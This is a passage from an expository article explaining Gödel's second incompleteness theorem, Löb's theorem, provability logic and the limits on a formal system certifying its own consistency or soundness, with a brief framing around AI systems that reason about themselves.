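# Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Löb's theorem and whether an AI system can certify its own soundness

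## What it would mean for a formal system to certify itself

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem and Löb's theorem limit how far a system of axioms can prove its own reliability. In 1931 Kurt Gödel published a proof that a consistent system containing a modest amount of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. In 1955 Martin Löb published a proof that such a system can prove "if P is provable in this system, then P is true" only when it can prove P itself.

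Gödel's and Löb's theorems matter to computing because a program that checks or searches for proofs works inside some formal system, and people who rely on the program would like to know whether it could certify its own correctness. AI safety researchers ask a version of the same question about AI systems that reason about themselves or about the systems they build. Ordinary speech doesn't distinguish checking a given proof line by line from trusting, in advance, proofs that nobody has seen yet. The theorems restrict this advance trust but don't prevent a system from checking individual proofs.

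### Formal systems, proofs and Peano arithmetic

A formal system, or theory, is a set of axioms together with rules for deriving new statements from old ones. The axioms need not be true, but a computer must be able to decide whether a given statement is an axiom and whether a given step follows a rule. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or the result of applying a rule to earlier statements, and the last statement is a theorem. A computer can therefore decide whether any given list is a proof, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains.

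The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), a theory of the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. A handful of its axioms fix how zero, "the next number", addition and multiplication behave: x + 0 = x is one, and x + (y + 1) = (x + y) + 1 is another. The rest come from a template, induction:

φ(0) ∧ ∀x[φ(x) → φ(x + 1)] → ∀x φ(x)

If zero has a property, and whenever a number has it, the next number does too, then every number has it. PA has one such axiom for each property φ expressible in the language of arithmetic. There are infinitely many of these axioms, but checking whether a given sentence is one of them is routine.

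A system can prove every instance of a claim and still be unable to prove the claim itself. An example is the statement that 0 + x = x for every x, which can be proved by induction. For x = 0, the axiom x + 0 = x gives 0 + 0 = 0. If 0 + x = x, then 0 + (x + 1) = (0 + x) + 1 = x + 1, so by induction the statement holds for every x. Without induction, what remains is a weak system called Robinson arithmetic, or Q, which proves 0 + 1 = 1, 0 + 2 = 2 and every other particular case, but does not prove the general statement.

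A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. It is sound if everything it proves is true. A sound system must be consistent, since a statement and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent system can still prove false statements.

### How arithmetic can describe its own proofs

The language of PA has names only for numbers, so to express statements about proofs in it, Gödel coded formulas and proofs as numbers. Each symbol gets a number, say 1 for "0" and 2 for "=", and these numbers become the exponents of successive primes. The formula 0 = 0 becomes 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90, and factoring 90 recovers the formula. Applying the same method to a list of formula codes gives every proof a single number. Other codes would also work, provided a machine can translate in both directions.

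The code turns "this list is a proof of that formula" into a relation between two numbers. A machine can decide this relation, so PA has a formula for it, Prf(x, y), which holds when x codes a proof of the formula coded by y. For any two particular numbers, PA proves either that the relation holds between them or that it does not.

The provability predicate, written □P, is the formula "there is a number x that codes a proof of P". If PA proves P, then PA also proves □P, because one can compute the number that codes the proof and verify it. If PA does not prove P, it may well be unable to prove that □P is false, since that would mean ruling out every number at once. Prf concerns only whether a given number codes a proof, so PA can settle it either way.

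With □ available, consistency takes one sentence. For a theory T, Con(T) is the sentence ¬□(0 = 1), with □ standing for provability in T: no number codes a proof in T that zero equals one. Soundness does not fit into one sentence, because Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can define truth for arithmetic. Logicians use a scheme in its place, the reflection principle:

□P → P

It has one instance for each sentence P, and each instance expresses that if T proves P, then P.

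### Four claims in order of strength

A system might make any of these claims about itself, the weakest first:

1. This one proof is valid: Prf(n, P) for a particular number n.
2. No contradiction is provable: Con(T).
3. Every provable statement of some simple class is true: □P → P for each P in the class.
4. Everything provable is true: □P → P for each P whatever.

Checking a given proof takes a finite computation, and if the proof is valid, even Q can prove that it is. But this doesn't show that the proof's conclusion is true, because a valid proof can start from false axioms.

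Consistency covers every proof the system could produce, and it also guarantees that certain statements the system proves are true. Suppose T contains Q and proves that a certain program never prints a negative number. If that were false, the program would print one at some step, T could verify that step by calculation, and T would then prove a contradiction. So if T is consistent, every statement of this "never" kind that it proves is true. Logicians call these statements Π₁ sentences.

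A consistent system can still prove false Σ₁ sentences, which say that something eventually happens, such as "this program halts". If PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, so adding the axiom that PA is inconsistent creates no contradiction. Under the same assumption, a program searching for a contradiction in PA runs forever, yet the enlarged system proves that it halts. Excluding such cases requires reflection for Σ₁ sentences, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy equates with a property called 1-consistency.

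Full soundness is stronger still, because it also covers statements with more layers of "some" and "every", such as "some input makes this program run forever". It includes consistency as a special case. Since T refutes 0 = 1, substituting 0 = 1 for P in the reflection principle gives Con(T).

What a certificate must establish depends on which of the system's theorems its reader will rely on. Consistency is enough for theorems that something never happens, but it is not enough for a reader who will act on a proof that some process eventually finishes, who needs Σ₁ reflection.

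### Hilbert's aim and Gödel's announcement

David Hilbert wanted such a certificate for all of mathematics. He had proved the axioms of geometry consistent by interpreting them in the real numbers, but this proof relied on the consistency of the theory of real numbers, and the paradoxes of set theory had made the available foundations for that theory look unsafe. The pressure grew in the early 1920s, when L. E. J. Brouwer and Hermann Weyl attacked the free use of infinite totalities. As Zach (2005) describes in *Hilbert’s Program Then and Now*, Hilbert proposed in 1921 to formalise classical mathematics in axioms and then prove the axioms consistent by "finitary" means alone, that is, by reasoning about concrete strings of signs that no critic could object to. This was to "dispose of the foundational questions in mathematics once and for all". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's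 *Hilbert’s Program*, one has to show that any given sequence of formulas is not a derivation of a contradiction.

In 1928 Hilbert told the international congress in Bologna that his collaborators had established the consistency of number theory and that only an elementary lemma was missing for analysis. On 7 September 1930, Gödel announced his first incompleteness theorem in a discussion remark at a conference in Königsberg. John von Neumann, who was in the audience, wrote to him on 20 November about a "remarkable" corollary, the unprovability of consistency, but Gödel had already found it and sent off the paper, which appeared in January 1931. Shortly afterwards von Neumann produced a counterexample to the procedure behind a consistency proof by Wilhelm Ackermann, one of Hilbert's collaborators. Logicians did go on to prove consistency results, but Zach (2026), in *Hilbert's Program and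 Infinity*, observes that the consistency proof itself let the infinite back in "through a back door".

### The theorems in words

By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, as improved by J. Barkley Rosser in 1936, any consistent formal system that can carry out a certain amount of elementary arithmetic leaves some arithmetical statement neither proved nor refuted. By the second theorem, if such a system T is consistent and has slightly more arithmetic than the first theorem needs, it does not prove Con(T), the arithmetical statement that expresses T's consistency.

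The second theorem is only about what can be derived in T, though people often read more into it. It leaves open whether a conclusive argument outside T can establish that T is consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this is possible for many theories.

Löb's theorem grew out of a question about self-referential sentences. Gödel had built a sentence that is provably equivalent to its own unprovability. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence H that is provably equivalent to its own provability, □H, is provable or independent of the axioms. Georg Kreisel pointed out in 1953 that the answer depends on how one expresses provability, and that contrived choices give opposite results. Löb's *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin* (1955) showed that H is provable for the standard provability predicate. Löb's first version treated only Henkin's sentence. Henkin, who refereed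 the paper for the journal, suggested the general form that now bears Löb's name.

By Löb's theorem, if T proves □P → P, then T proves P. The theorem applies to Henkin's sentence H because T proves that H and □H are equivalent, which includes the implication □H → H.

Goldbach's conjecture illustrates how this limits self-trust. The conjecture, still an open problem, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Nearly every mathematician would grant that if PA proves the conjecture, then the conjecture is true. But PA can prove that conditional only if it also proves the conjecture, which makes the conditional unnecessary. More generally, reflection would be useful when P has no known proof and we want to know in advance that a proof could be relied on, but PA can prove that instance of reflection only if P is already a theorem. Gödel's theorem follows from Löb's when P is 0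 = 1. A consistent system does not prove 0 = 1, so by Löb's theorem it does not prove □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, which is equivalent to its own consistency.

### What such a proof would be worth

If a system is under suspicion, a proof of its own consistency would be close to worthless, so the second theorem is less of a loss than it may seem.

An inconsistent system proves every statement. Suppose a system T proves both A and not-A, and let B be any statement. A implies "A or B", which together with not-A implies B. So T proves that 0 = 1, that Goldbach's conjecture is true, that it is false, and also Con(T), the statement that T is consistent. The course notes *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* conclude that even if a consistent theory could prove its own consistency, the proof would be no reason to believe that the theory is consistent.

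The same point holds in terms of probability. An inconsistent T is certain to prove Con(T), and a consistent T can be no more likely to do so. Learning that T proves Con(T) therefore can't make a doubter more confident that T is consistent, though the logician Sergei Artemov has replied to this argument. For the systems Gödel's theorem covers, the proof would in fact show that T is inconsistent, since, as MathWorld's *Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* states, such a system proves its own consistency if and only if it is inconsistent.

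Hilbert wanted to use a weak, uncontroversial theory to prove the consistency of a strong, doubtful one such as set theory, rather than have the strong theory prove its own consistency. Such a proof would have been informative because a reader could accept the weak theory while still doubting the strong one. The second theorem undermines this plan because, if the strong theory cannot prove its own consistency, a weaker theory whose theorems it contains cannot prove the strong theory's consistency either.

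One can also add Con(T) to T as a new axiom. The enlarged system then has a one-line proof that T is consistent, and any proof checker will accept it. But the reader learns only that whoever chose the axioms believes T is consistent. A proof gives its reader a reason to believe the conclusion when it starts from premises the reader already accepts, and here the conclusion is one of the premises. A program that ends every run by printing "all results verified" offers the same kind of assurance. The enlarged system has not certified itself either, because the new axiom is about T's consistency, and the enlarged system cannot prove its own.

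Stephen Kleene considered a stronger version, in which the added axiom is "There is no proof of 0 = 1 from T together with this sentence." Gödel's coding makes it possible to write such a sentence, and the resulting system proves its own consistency in one line. If T contains PA, the second theorem applies to the new system, which must therefore be inconsistent, even if T alone is sound.

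## Deriving the second incompleteness theorem and Löb's theorem

Both theorems follow from three properties of the provability predicate and a method for building sentences that refer to themselves. The proofs use no other facts about Peano arithmetic, so they apply unchanged to any system with the same properties.

We write T ⊢ A to mean that T proves A. This is easy to confuse with □A, which is a sentence of arithmetic that T may or may not prove. T ⊢ A is a claim about T, made in English from outside T.

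### The derivability conditions

The three properties, which logicians call the derivability conditions, hold for all sentences A and B:

- D1: if T ⊢ A, then T ⊢ □A.
- D2: T ⊢ □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- D3: T ⊢ □A → □□A.

By D1, if T proves a statement, it also proves that the statement is provable, by checking the proof's code number. By D2, T proves that if A → B and A are both provable, then so is B, because a proof of A → B, followed by a proof of A and then the line B, is a proof of B. D3 is D1 formalized inside T, so T proves that if A is provable, then "A is provable" is provable too.

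D1 is different from the implication A → □A, which means that A is provable if it is true. T does not prove this implication for every A. D3 is the special case of the implication in which A is itself a claim of provability. If such a claim is true, a calculation can confirm it, and T can prove this fact.

For PA, the course chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency* derives D1 in a few lines and D2 in a few more. D3 takes about a dozen pages, because the whole argument for D1 has to be formalized in PA. Gödel never worked through these details in print. *Some abstract versions of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem based on non-classical logics* (2016) says that his 1931 paper sketched the second theorem's proof and promised full details in a later publication. Hilbert and his collaborator Paul Bernays supplied the details in a 1939 textbook, using a more complicated set of conditions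 than D1–D3. Löb took four conditions from them and added D3, which he derived from the others.

### The diagonal lemma

The other ingredient is the diagonal lemma. Let C(x) be any formula of arithmetic with one free variable, and write ⌜B⌝ for the code number of a sentence B. The lemma states that for every such C there is a sentence B with

T ⊢ B ↔ C(⌜B⌝)

For any property of code numbers that arithmetic can express, some sentence is provably equivalent to the claim that its own code number has that property.

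Arithmetic has no phrase like "this sentence", so the self-reference has to come from substitution. If a formula F(x) has code number n, substituting n for x gives F(n), a sentence about the code number of F(x). Let d(n) be the code number of F(n). A machine can compute d, so arithmetic can express it. Given C, form the formula C(d(x)), let m be its code number, and let B be the sentence C(d(m)).

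By definition, d(m) is the code number of the formula we get by replacing x with m in the formula with code m. The formula with code m is C(d(x)), and replacing x with m gives C(d(m)), which is B. So d(m) is the code number of B. T can prove this by calculation, and therefore proves that B is equivalent to C(⌜B⌝). Programmers use the same trick to write a program that prints its own source code.

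The lemma produces Gödel's sentence G if C(x) means "the sentence with code x is not provable", and Henkin's sentence H if C(x) means "the sentence with code x is provable". Löb took C(x) to mean "if the sentence with code x is provable, then P".

### Löb's theorem, line by line

Löb's choice resembles a paradox in ordinary language, which he described at the end of his paper. Let B be the sentence "If this sentence is true, then so is A", where A is any sentence. Suppose B is true. Then the conditional holds and its "if" part is true, so A is true. We have now shown that if B is true, then A is true. This conditional is B itself, so B is true, and therefore A is true. Since A was arbitrary, every sentence is true. The argument doesn't use the word "not", and Löb pointed out that it can therefore test the consistency of formal systems that have no symbol for negation.

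Arithmetic avoids the paradox because it cannot express truth. With "provable" in place of "true", the same reasoning derives only "P is provable" from "this sentence is provable". Deriving P also requires the premise □P → P, which is the hypothesis of Löb's theorem.

So suppose that T ⊢ □P → P. By the diagonal lemma there is a sentence L with T ⊢ L ↔ (□L → P). Then T proves each of the following lines:

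1. L → (□L → P) (half of the equivalence for L)
2. □(L → (□L → P)) (from line 1 by D1)
3. □L → □(□L → P) (from line 2 by D2)
4. □L → (□□L → □P) (from line 3 by D2)
5. □L → □□L (D3)
6. □L → □P (from lines 4 and 5)
7. □P → P (the hypothesis)
8. □L → P (from lines 6 and 7)
9. L (from line 8 and the other half of the equivalence)
10. □L (from line 9 by D1)
11. P (from lines 8 and 10)

The first six lines hold for every P and establish that if L has a proof, then so does P. Only line 7 uses the hypothesis that T proves the reflection instance for P.

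Given a T-proof of □P → P (that P holds if T proves it), a program can add the lines of the proof above, fill in the routine steps between them, and print a T-proof of P. Conversely, if T proves P, it also proves □P → P, because an implication is provable whenever its conclusion is. So T proves □P → P for exactly those P that it proves.

### From Löb's theorem to Gödel's, and back

The second incompleteness theorem is the case of Löb's theorem in which P is 0 = 1. The hypothesis is then equivalent to T proving Con(T), and the conclusion is that T proves a contradiction.

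With this choice of P, the sentence L becomes equivalent to ¬□L, so L is Gödel's sentence G. Line 6 becomes □G → □(0 = 1), or, turned around:

Con(T) → ¬□G

T proves that if T is consistent, then G is not provable. This implication is half of the first incompleteness theorem, and Gödel's own sketch of the second theorem used it. If T could also prove Con(T), it could prove ¬□G and therefore G, but by the first theorem a consistent T does not prove G. *Teaching Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2023) observes that the proof of the first theorem needs only D1, while the second theorem also needs D2 and D3. The extra conditions are needed to carry out the first theorem's reasoning within T.

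The second incompleteness theorem also implies Löb's theorem. Suppose again that T ⊢ □P → P, and let U be T with ¬P added as an axiom.

1. U proves ¬P, and it also proves □P → P, so it proves ¬□P.
2. U is inconsistent exactly when T proves P. If T together with ¬P leads to a contradiction, then T proves P by contradiction. If T proves P, then U proves both P and ¬P. T can carry out this argument, so U proves that ¬□P is equivalent to Con(U).
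3. So U proves Con(U).
4. By the second incompleteness theorem for U, U is inconsistent.
5. By the equivalence in step 2, T proves P.

*Gödel II and Löb's theorem* gives a shorter version that goes directly from step 1 to the inconsistency of U. The derivation here includes step 2 because □ stands for provability in T, while the second incompleteness theorem concerns what U proves about U.

This route shows why reflection is so hard to prove for even a single sentence. To prove that if P is provable, then P is true, T has to cover the case in which P is false, and in that case the reflection instance amounts to the consistency of T plus ¬P.

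Smorynski (2012), in the mailing-list thread *Kreisel, Löb, and G2*, stated that Löb's theorem for T is equivalent to the second incompleteness theorem for all finite extensions of T, meaning T with any finite number of axioms added. It is unclear who noticed this first. Smorynski rediscovered the proof by accident in about 1974. Dana Scott told him that Kreisel had found it a couple of decades earlier, but Kreisel denied ever having seen it. In his published history, quoted in another message in the thread, Smorynski writes that Saul Kripke showed the proof to colleagues in 1967.

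### An open conjecture

The Riemann hypothesis (RH) is an unproved conjecture from 1859 about the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. It is equivalent to the claim that a certain inequality, checkable by calculation, holds for every positive whole number n. PA can therefore express RH as a Π₁ sentence, a claim that something never happens.

As with Goldbach's conjecture, most mathematicians would accept □RH → RH without knowing whether RH is true. But if PA could prove □RH → RH, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove RH. If RH were in fact false, PA would then prove a falsehood, which Critch (2016) says in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* would be "very bad news for the soundness of our proof system".

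If RH is false, the inequality fails for some particular n, and PA can confirm the failure by calculation. PA would then refute RH as well as prove it, so it would be inconsistent, which is worse than being unsound. If RH is true, this problem doesn't arise, but anyone who proved the conditional would also have settled RH.

The false case also shows that the conditional depends on the consistency of PA. If PA refutes RH, then within PA the statement □RH → RH is equivalent to ¬□RH, the claim that PA fails to prove RH. This claim implies that PA is consistent, because an inconsistent system proves everything. A guarantee given before anyone knows whether RH is true has to hold in this case too. Con(PA) in turn implies the conditional, because a consistent PA proves only true Π₁ sentences. So mathematicians who accept □RH → RH are relying on the consistency of PA, which PA itself cannot prove.

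### A consistent theory that proves its own inconsistency

Let N be PA plus the axiom □(0 = 1), where □ stands for provability in PA. This axiom expresses that PA is inconsistent. Assume that PA is sound, and therefore consistent.

N is consistent, because PA does not prove Con(PA) and so cannot refute the added axiom.

N also proves its own inconsistency. Every proof in PA is also a proof in N, and N can prove this, so N proves □(0 = 1) → □ₙ(0 = 1), where □ₙ means provability in N. The left-hand side is an axiom of N, so N proves □ₙ(0 = 1), the negation of Con(N).

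N is therefore unsound, because it is consistent but proves that it is inconsistent. For each particular number, N also proves that this number does not code a PA-proof of 0 = 1, since PA settles every such case by calculation. Yet N proves that some number does code one. This makes N ω-inconsistent. It is not inconsistent in the ordinary sense, because N would have to derive "no number codes such a proof" from infinitely many cases, and a proof has only finitely many lines.

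N refutes an instance of its own reflection principle, □ₙ(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, because it proves □ₙ(0 = 1) and refutes 0 = 1. PA is sound, so it neither proves nor refutes the corresponding sentence about itself. Since N also proves that every sentence follows from a contradiction, it proves □ₙP for every sentence P, including sentences it cannot prove.

All this happens even though N meets the three derivability conditions. D1 guarantees that if a system proves A, it also proves □A. The converse holds for PA but fails for N. If PA proves that a proof of A exists, then one does exist, because PA is sound. Someone who receives a proof of □P from an unfamiliar system, without a proof of P, therefore needs separate grounds for believing that the system proves no false existence claims.

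### A proof in hand and a proof that merely exists

If the system supplies the proof itself, the difficulty disappears. For every particular number t and every sentence P,

PA ⊢ Prf(t, P) → P

Nogina (2014), in *On a Hierarchy of Reflection Principles in Peano Arithmetic*, calls this explicit reflection and proves it by two cases, neither of which assumes anything about PA's reliability. If t codes a proof of P, then PA proves P, and so it proves any implication that ends in P. If t does not code a proof of P, then PA can confirm this by calculation, and so it proves any implication whose premise is that t codes a proof of P.

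Ordinary reflection, □P → P, may look like a mere summary of these results. By definition □P means "some x codes a proof of P", so □P → P is logically equivalent to

∀x (Prf(x, P) → P)

PA proves this statement for each particular number x. By Löb's theorem, it proves the general statement only if it proves P. Robinson arithmetic similarly proves each instance of 0 + x = x but not the general statement. Adding induction makes that general statement provable, but PA already has induction and still can't prove the general statement here unless it proves P. When P is 0 = 1, PA proves of each number that it does not code a proof of a contradiction, and the general statement is Con(PA). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* uses this example to show that "each case is provable" does not imply "it is provable that all cases hold".

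The two cases in the proof of explicit reflection show why the separate results don't combine into a proof of the general statement. The argument in PA uses a calculation with t if t is not a proof of P, and t itself if it is. Both cases need a specific t, but a proof of the general statement would have to cover every t in advance. A proof checker that works in PA can accept P after checking a proof of it, but it cannot in general prove beforehand that whatever passes the check will be true.

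Between explicit and ordinary reflection, Nogina found infinitely many principles of increasing strength:

1. Prf(t, P) → P
2. □Prf(t, P) → P
3. □□Prf(t, P) → P, and so on, with one more □ each time

Ordinary reflection is stronger than all of them. PA proves every instance of the first principle, but not once a single □ is added. □Prf(t, P) → P means that if PA proves that t is a proof of P, then P is true. Using this principle is like relying on a report that someone else has checked a proof, rather than checking it oneself. It is stronger than explicit reflection, even though its premise concerns one fixed t that anybody could check. If t is not a proof of P, then PA proves that it isn't, so PA would be inconsistent if it also proved that t is a proof of P. Excluding this requires Con(PA), and the principle as a whole is equivalent to Con(PA). A companion paper, *On Logic of Formal Provability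 and Explicit Proofs* (2014), gives a short proof that PA cannot prove the principle, using the case where P is 0 = 1, which amounts to the consistency statement.

With the two in the other order, PA proves the conditional Prf(t, □P) → P for every t and P, so given an actual PA-proof that P is provable, PA can prove P. This result depends on the soundness of PA, and it fails for the unsound theory N. There is an actual proof t in N of □ₙ(0 = 1). N proves that t is such a proof, so if N also proved the corresponding conditional, it would prove 0 = 1.

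### Löb's theorem inside the system, and the logic GL

PA can prove Löb's theorem about itself. For every sentence P,

PA ⊢ □(□P → P) → □P

In words, PA proves that if PA proves the reflection instance for P, then PA proves P. To derive this, let R be □P → P and let S be the displayed sentence, □R → □P. By D2, □S implies □□R → □□P. By D3, □R implies □□R. By D2 again, □R implies □□P → □P. Together, □S and □R imply □P, so PA proves □S → S. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves S.

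These arguments use only the rules for □ and don't depend on the internal structure of P or on any code number, so the rules can be studied separately. The resulting system is called GL, after Gödel and Löb. Its axioms are the laws of propositional logic, D2 and □(□P → P) → □P, and its rules allow one to infer B from A and A → B, and □A from A. D3 needn't be an axiom, because it follows from the axioms and rules above. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Löb axiom first appeared in this form in 1963, in a paper by Timothy Smiley on the logical basis of ethics that did not deal with arithmetic.

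In 1976 Robert Solovay proved that GL is complete for PA. A formula built from sentence letters, □ and the logical connectives is a theorem of GL exactly when PA proves every sentence obtained by replacing the letters with sentences of arithmetic and □ with the provability predicate. GL is also decidable, meaning that a program can determine whether any given formula is a theorem, although no program can do the same for PA. A computer can therefore settle whether PA proves every instance of a general principle of self-trust, provided the principle can be written in this notation.

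The method is to search for a counterexample in the form of a finite tree. Each point of the tree assigns true or false to the sentence letters, and □A counts as true at a point if A is true at every point above it. A formula is a theorem of GL exactly when it is true at every point of every such tree. A tree with a single point, where P is false, is a counterexample to □P → P. Nothing lies above the point, so □P is true there by default, and the implication fails. □(0 = 1) is also true at that point, which is the situation the extra axiom of N describes.

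GL also shows that the self-reference in Löb's proof can be eliminated. Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved in 1975 that any sentence defined in terms of its own provability, as L and G are, is equivalent to one that doesn't refer to itself. For Gödel's sentence G, the equivalent is Con(T). For L, it is □P → P, the reflection instance for P. Substituting □P → P for L in the formula □L → P gives □(□P → P) → P. Since GL proves □(□P → P) equivalent to □P, this reduces to □P → P, as required.

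Adding □P → P to GL as an axiom for every P would make the system inconsistent. From □P → P one could infer □(□P → P), the Löb axiom would give □P, and the new axiom would then give P, whatever P was. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, raises this problem for the standard logics of knowledge, which read □ as "the agent knows that" and include □P → P because only truths can be known. Those logics are consistent, and the contradiction appears only when one adds self-referential sentences like L. Ahrenbach argues that one should add them, since people can reason about such sentences. Whether to do so is debatable for knowledge, but in arithmetic the diagonal lemma guarantees that such sentences exist.

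GL is the provability logic of many theories besides PA. In 1991 de Jongh and others proved Solovay's result for every theory that contains a modest amount of induction, proves that powers of two always exist, and proves no false sentence of the form "some number has this checkable property". N fails the last requirement. Every theorem of GL holds for N, but N also proves □ₙ(0 = 1), whose corresponding formula is not a theorem of GL.

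## Checking whether the theorems apply to a given system

Logicians have built several systems and formulas that yield a proof of self-consistency in some form, and none of them contradicts Gödel. Each drops a condition of the second incompleteness theorem. Anyone presented with such a proof should find out which condition it drops, and what is lost as a result. There are four conditions to check:

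1. A program can list the system's axioms.
2. The system contains enough arithmetic.
3. Its provability predicate □ meets the derivability conditions D1–D3.
4. The consistency sentence is ¬□(0 = 1), and □ describes the axioms in a way that a program could follow.

*Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof that a consistent theory T in the language of arithmetic does not prove Con(T) if T is stronger than IΣ₁ and its axioms have a Δ₁ definition. IΣ₁ is PA with induction only for Σ₁ formulas, and a program can decide whether any given number satisfies a Δ₁ definition. For such a theory the standard □ meets D1–D3 automatically, so the last two conditions need checking only when someone has used a non-standard predicate.

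The system doesn't need quantifiers. *Auto formalisation of Goedel's Second Incompleteness Theorem in Binary Recursive Arithmetic* (2026) treats a system without them, in which the consistency statement is the formula "x does not code a proof of 0 = 1", with x as a free variable. Its proof of the theorem is a function that turns any derivation of this formula into a derivation of 0 = 1.

A system that fails one of the conditions may still be unable to prove its own consistency, but this version of the theorem doesn't determine whether it can.

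### Axioms that no program can list

True arithmetic, the theory whose axioms are all the true sentences of arithmetic, is consistent and complete, and it proves Con(PA) in one line. But no program can list its axioms, so nobody can check its proofs. It also has no consistency sentence of its own, because that sentence would need an arithmetical formula for "provable in true arithmetic". Provable in true arithmetic is the same as true, and Tarski proved that no arithmetical formula defines truth.

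A program that lists the axioms is enough, even if no program can decide whether a given sentence is one of them. William Craig's trick replaces the nth axiom on the list, A, with "A and A and … and A", containing n copies of A. The new axioms prove the same theorems, and a program can recognise one by counting the copies and checking that the nth entry on the original list is A.

### Arithmetic without multiplication

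*Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2020) notes that Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication, can be complete. Its language is too limited to describe proofs, so the theory can't state its own consistency.

Dan Willard's self-verifying systems, which he began publishing in 1993, can describe their own proofs. They treat multiplication as a relation and can confirm that 6 × 7 = 42 without proving that every two numbers have a product. Willard then adds a version of Kleene's self-referential consistency axiom. Adding that axiom to PA produces a contradiction, but Willard's system stays consistent and proves its own consistency in one line.

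Multiplication matters because it produces large numbers quickly. Starting from 2, doubling n times gives a number with about n binary digits, while squaring n times gives one with about 2ⁿ. Roughly speaking, Gödel's argument uses code numbers much longer than the ones it starts from, and a system that doesn't guarantee that any two numbers have a product cannot prove that these longer numbers exist.

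Systems that escape the second incompleteness theorem do so only narrowly. In *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results*, Willard (2011) reports that two of his constructions fail if one adds the assumption that every two numbers have a product. Both use semantic tableaux, a proof method that breaks a sentence into its parts and does without intermediate lemmas. A similar construction fails if one allows modus ponens, the step from A and A → B to B, for sentences with two layers of quantifiers. Another still works if one adds something like a computer's floating-point multiplication.

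These systems therefore do without a fact that ordinary mathematics uses constantly, and the tableau versions also restrict the use of lemmas. Their consistency proof only cites an axiom, so a reader's reason for believing its conclusion has to be Willard's argument, made outside the system, that adding the axiom does not introduce a contradiction.

### Rosser's notion of proof

Rosser altered the notion of proof when he improved the first incompleteness theorem. A Rosser proof of a sentence is an ordinary proof of it, provided no proof of the sentence's negation has a smaller code number. A theory is Rosser consistent if it has no Rosser proof of 0 = 1.

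A consistent theory T with a little arithmetic can prove that it has no Rosser proof of 0 = 1. T has a proof of 0 ≠ 1, with some code k. A Rosser proof of 0 = 1 would need a code smaller than k, since otherwise the proof of 0 ≠ 1 would come before it. Only finitely many numbers are smaller than k, and T can check by calculation that none of them codes a proof of 0 = 1.

The argument never uses the consistency of T beyond k. If the first contradiction in T comes after k, the same calculation still works. Heck (2019), in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, points out that even Robinson arithmetic proves the Rosser consistency of many inconsistent theories.

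Suppose T is consistent. Then the sentences with a Rosser proof are exactly the theorems of T. But T also proves Rosser consistency, so the Rosser provability predicate cannot satisfy all three of D1–D3. It satisfies D1, so it must fail D2 or D3.

Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, gives a cruder example, where the failure is easy to locate. Let □\*P mean "P is provable and P is not the sentence 0 = 1". Then ¬□\*(0 = 1) is trivial to prove. For D2 to hold with 1 = 1 as A and 0 = 1 as B, T would have to prove that 1 = 1 → 0 = 1 has no proof, because □\*(1 = 1) is provable and □\*(0 = 1) is refutable. That statement is equivalent to Con(T).

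### Feferman's description of the axioms

Solomon Feferman kept the ordinary notion of proof but changed how the provability formula describes the axioms. *Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic* (2016) reports that his predicate is true of the same sentences as ordinary provability, yet PA proves the consistency statement built from it.

In one form of the construction, a number x counts as an axiom if x codes an axiom of PA and the PA axioms with codes up to x are jointly consistent. Suppose someone derived 0 = 1 from axioms that meet this description, and let m be the largest code among them. Because m meets the description, the axioms with codes up to m are consistent, so the derivation cannot exist. PA can carry out this argument.

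PA also proves, for each finite set of its axioms, that the set is consistent. So if PA is sound, the added clause excludes nothing, and the description picks out exactly PA's axioms. PA can prove that the description fits each axiom individually, but not that it fits all of them, because that would imply Con(PA).

If PA were inconsistent, Feferman's formula would describe only the axioms that come before the point where a contradiction becomes derivable, and that smaller theory would be consistent by definition. A proof checker also couldn't use the formula, because to decide whether a line is an axiom, it would first have to establish that none of infinitely many possible derivations ends in a contradiction. This is why the machine-checked theorem requires a Δ₁ definition. D1 and D2 hold for Feferman's predicate, so D3 fails.

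### Logic without excluded middle

Ford (2026) observes in *Computable Quantification in Reflective Grounded Arithmetic* that informal statements of Gödel's theorems usually leave out that their proofs assume classical logic. Intuitionistic logic, which drops the law that every sentence is true or false, doesn't avoid the second theorem. Ford's systems depart further from the usual rules.

*Reasoning Around Paradox with Grounded Deduction* (Ford, 2024) allows paradoxical definitions such as "L is the negation of L" and blocks the contradiction by adding premises to certain inference rules. These premises require showing that a sentence has a truth value before reasoning from the supposition that it is true. Löb's paradox begins by supposing that its self-referential sentence is true. In Ford's logic, the paradoxical conclusion therefore follows only if that sentence has a truth value, and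 nobody can show that it does.

In reflective grounded arithmetic, a universal statement is true when the system's own proof search certifies the general case, and false when the search refutes the statement for a particular number. Because statements can also lack a truth value, the system can have a truth predicate of the kind that Tarski ruled out for classical systems. *Internalized Truth in Reflective Grounded Arithmetic* (Ford, 2026) defines such a predicate and verifies the work in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.

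According to Artemov's *Provability of Consistency* (2026), Ford's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems in Grounded Arithmetic* (2026) derives the consistency sentence with a new inference rule called adoption, which makes the system strictly stronger. A user of the system therefore gives up unrestricted classical reasoning and still has to accept an extra rule to get the consistency sentence.

### Consistency as a series of statements

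Sergei Artemov leaves PA, its logic and its notion of proof as they are. He accepts the second incompleteness theorem but denies that Con(PA) expresses what Hilbert meant by consistency. In *The Provability of Consistency* (2019) and the papers that followed, he holds that consistency is a series of statements, one for each number:

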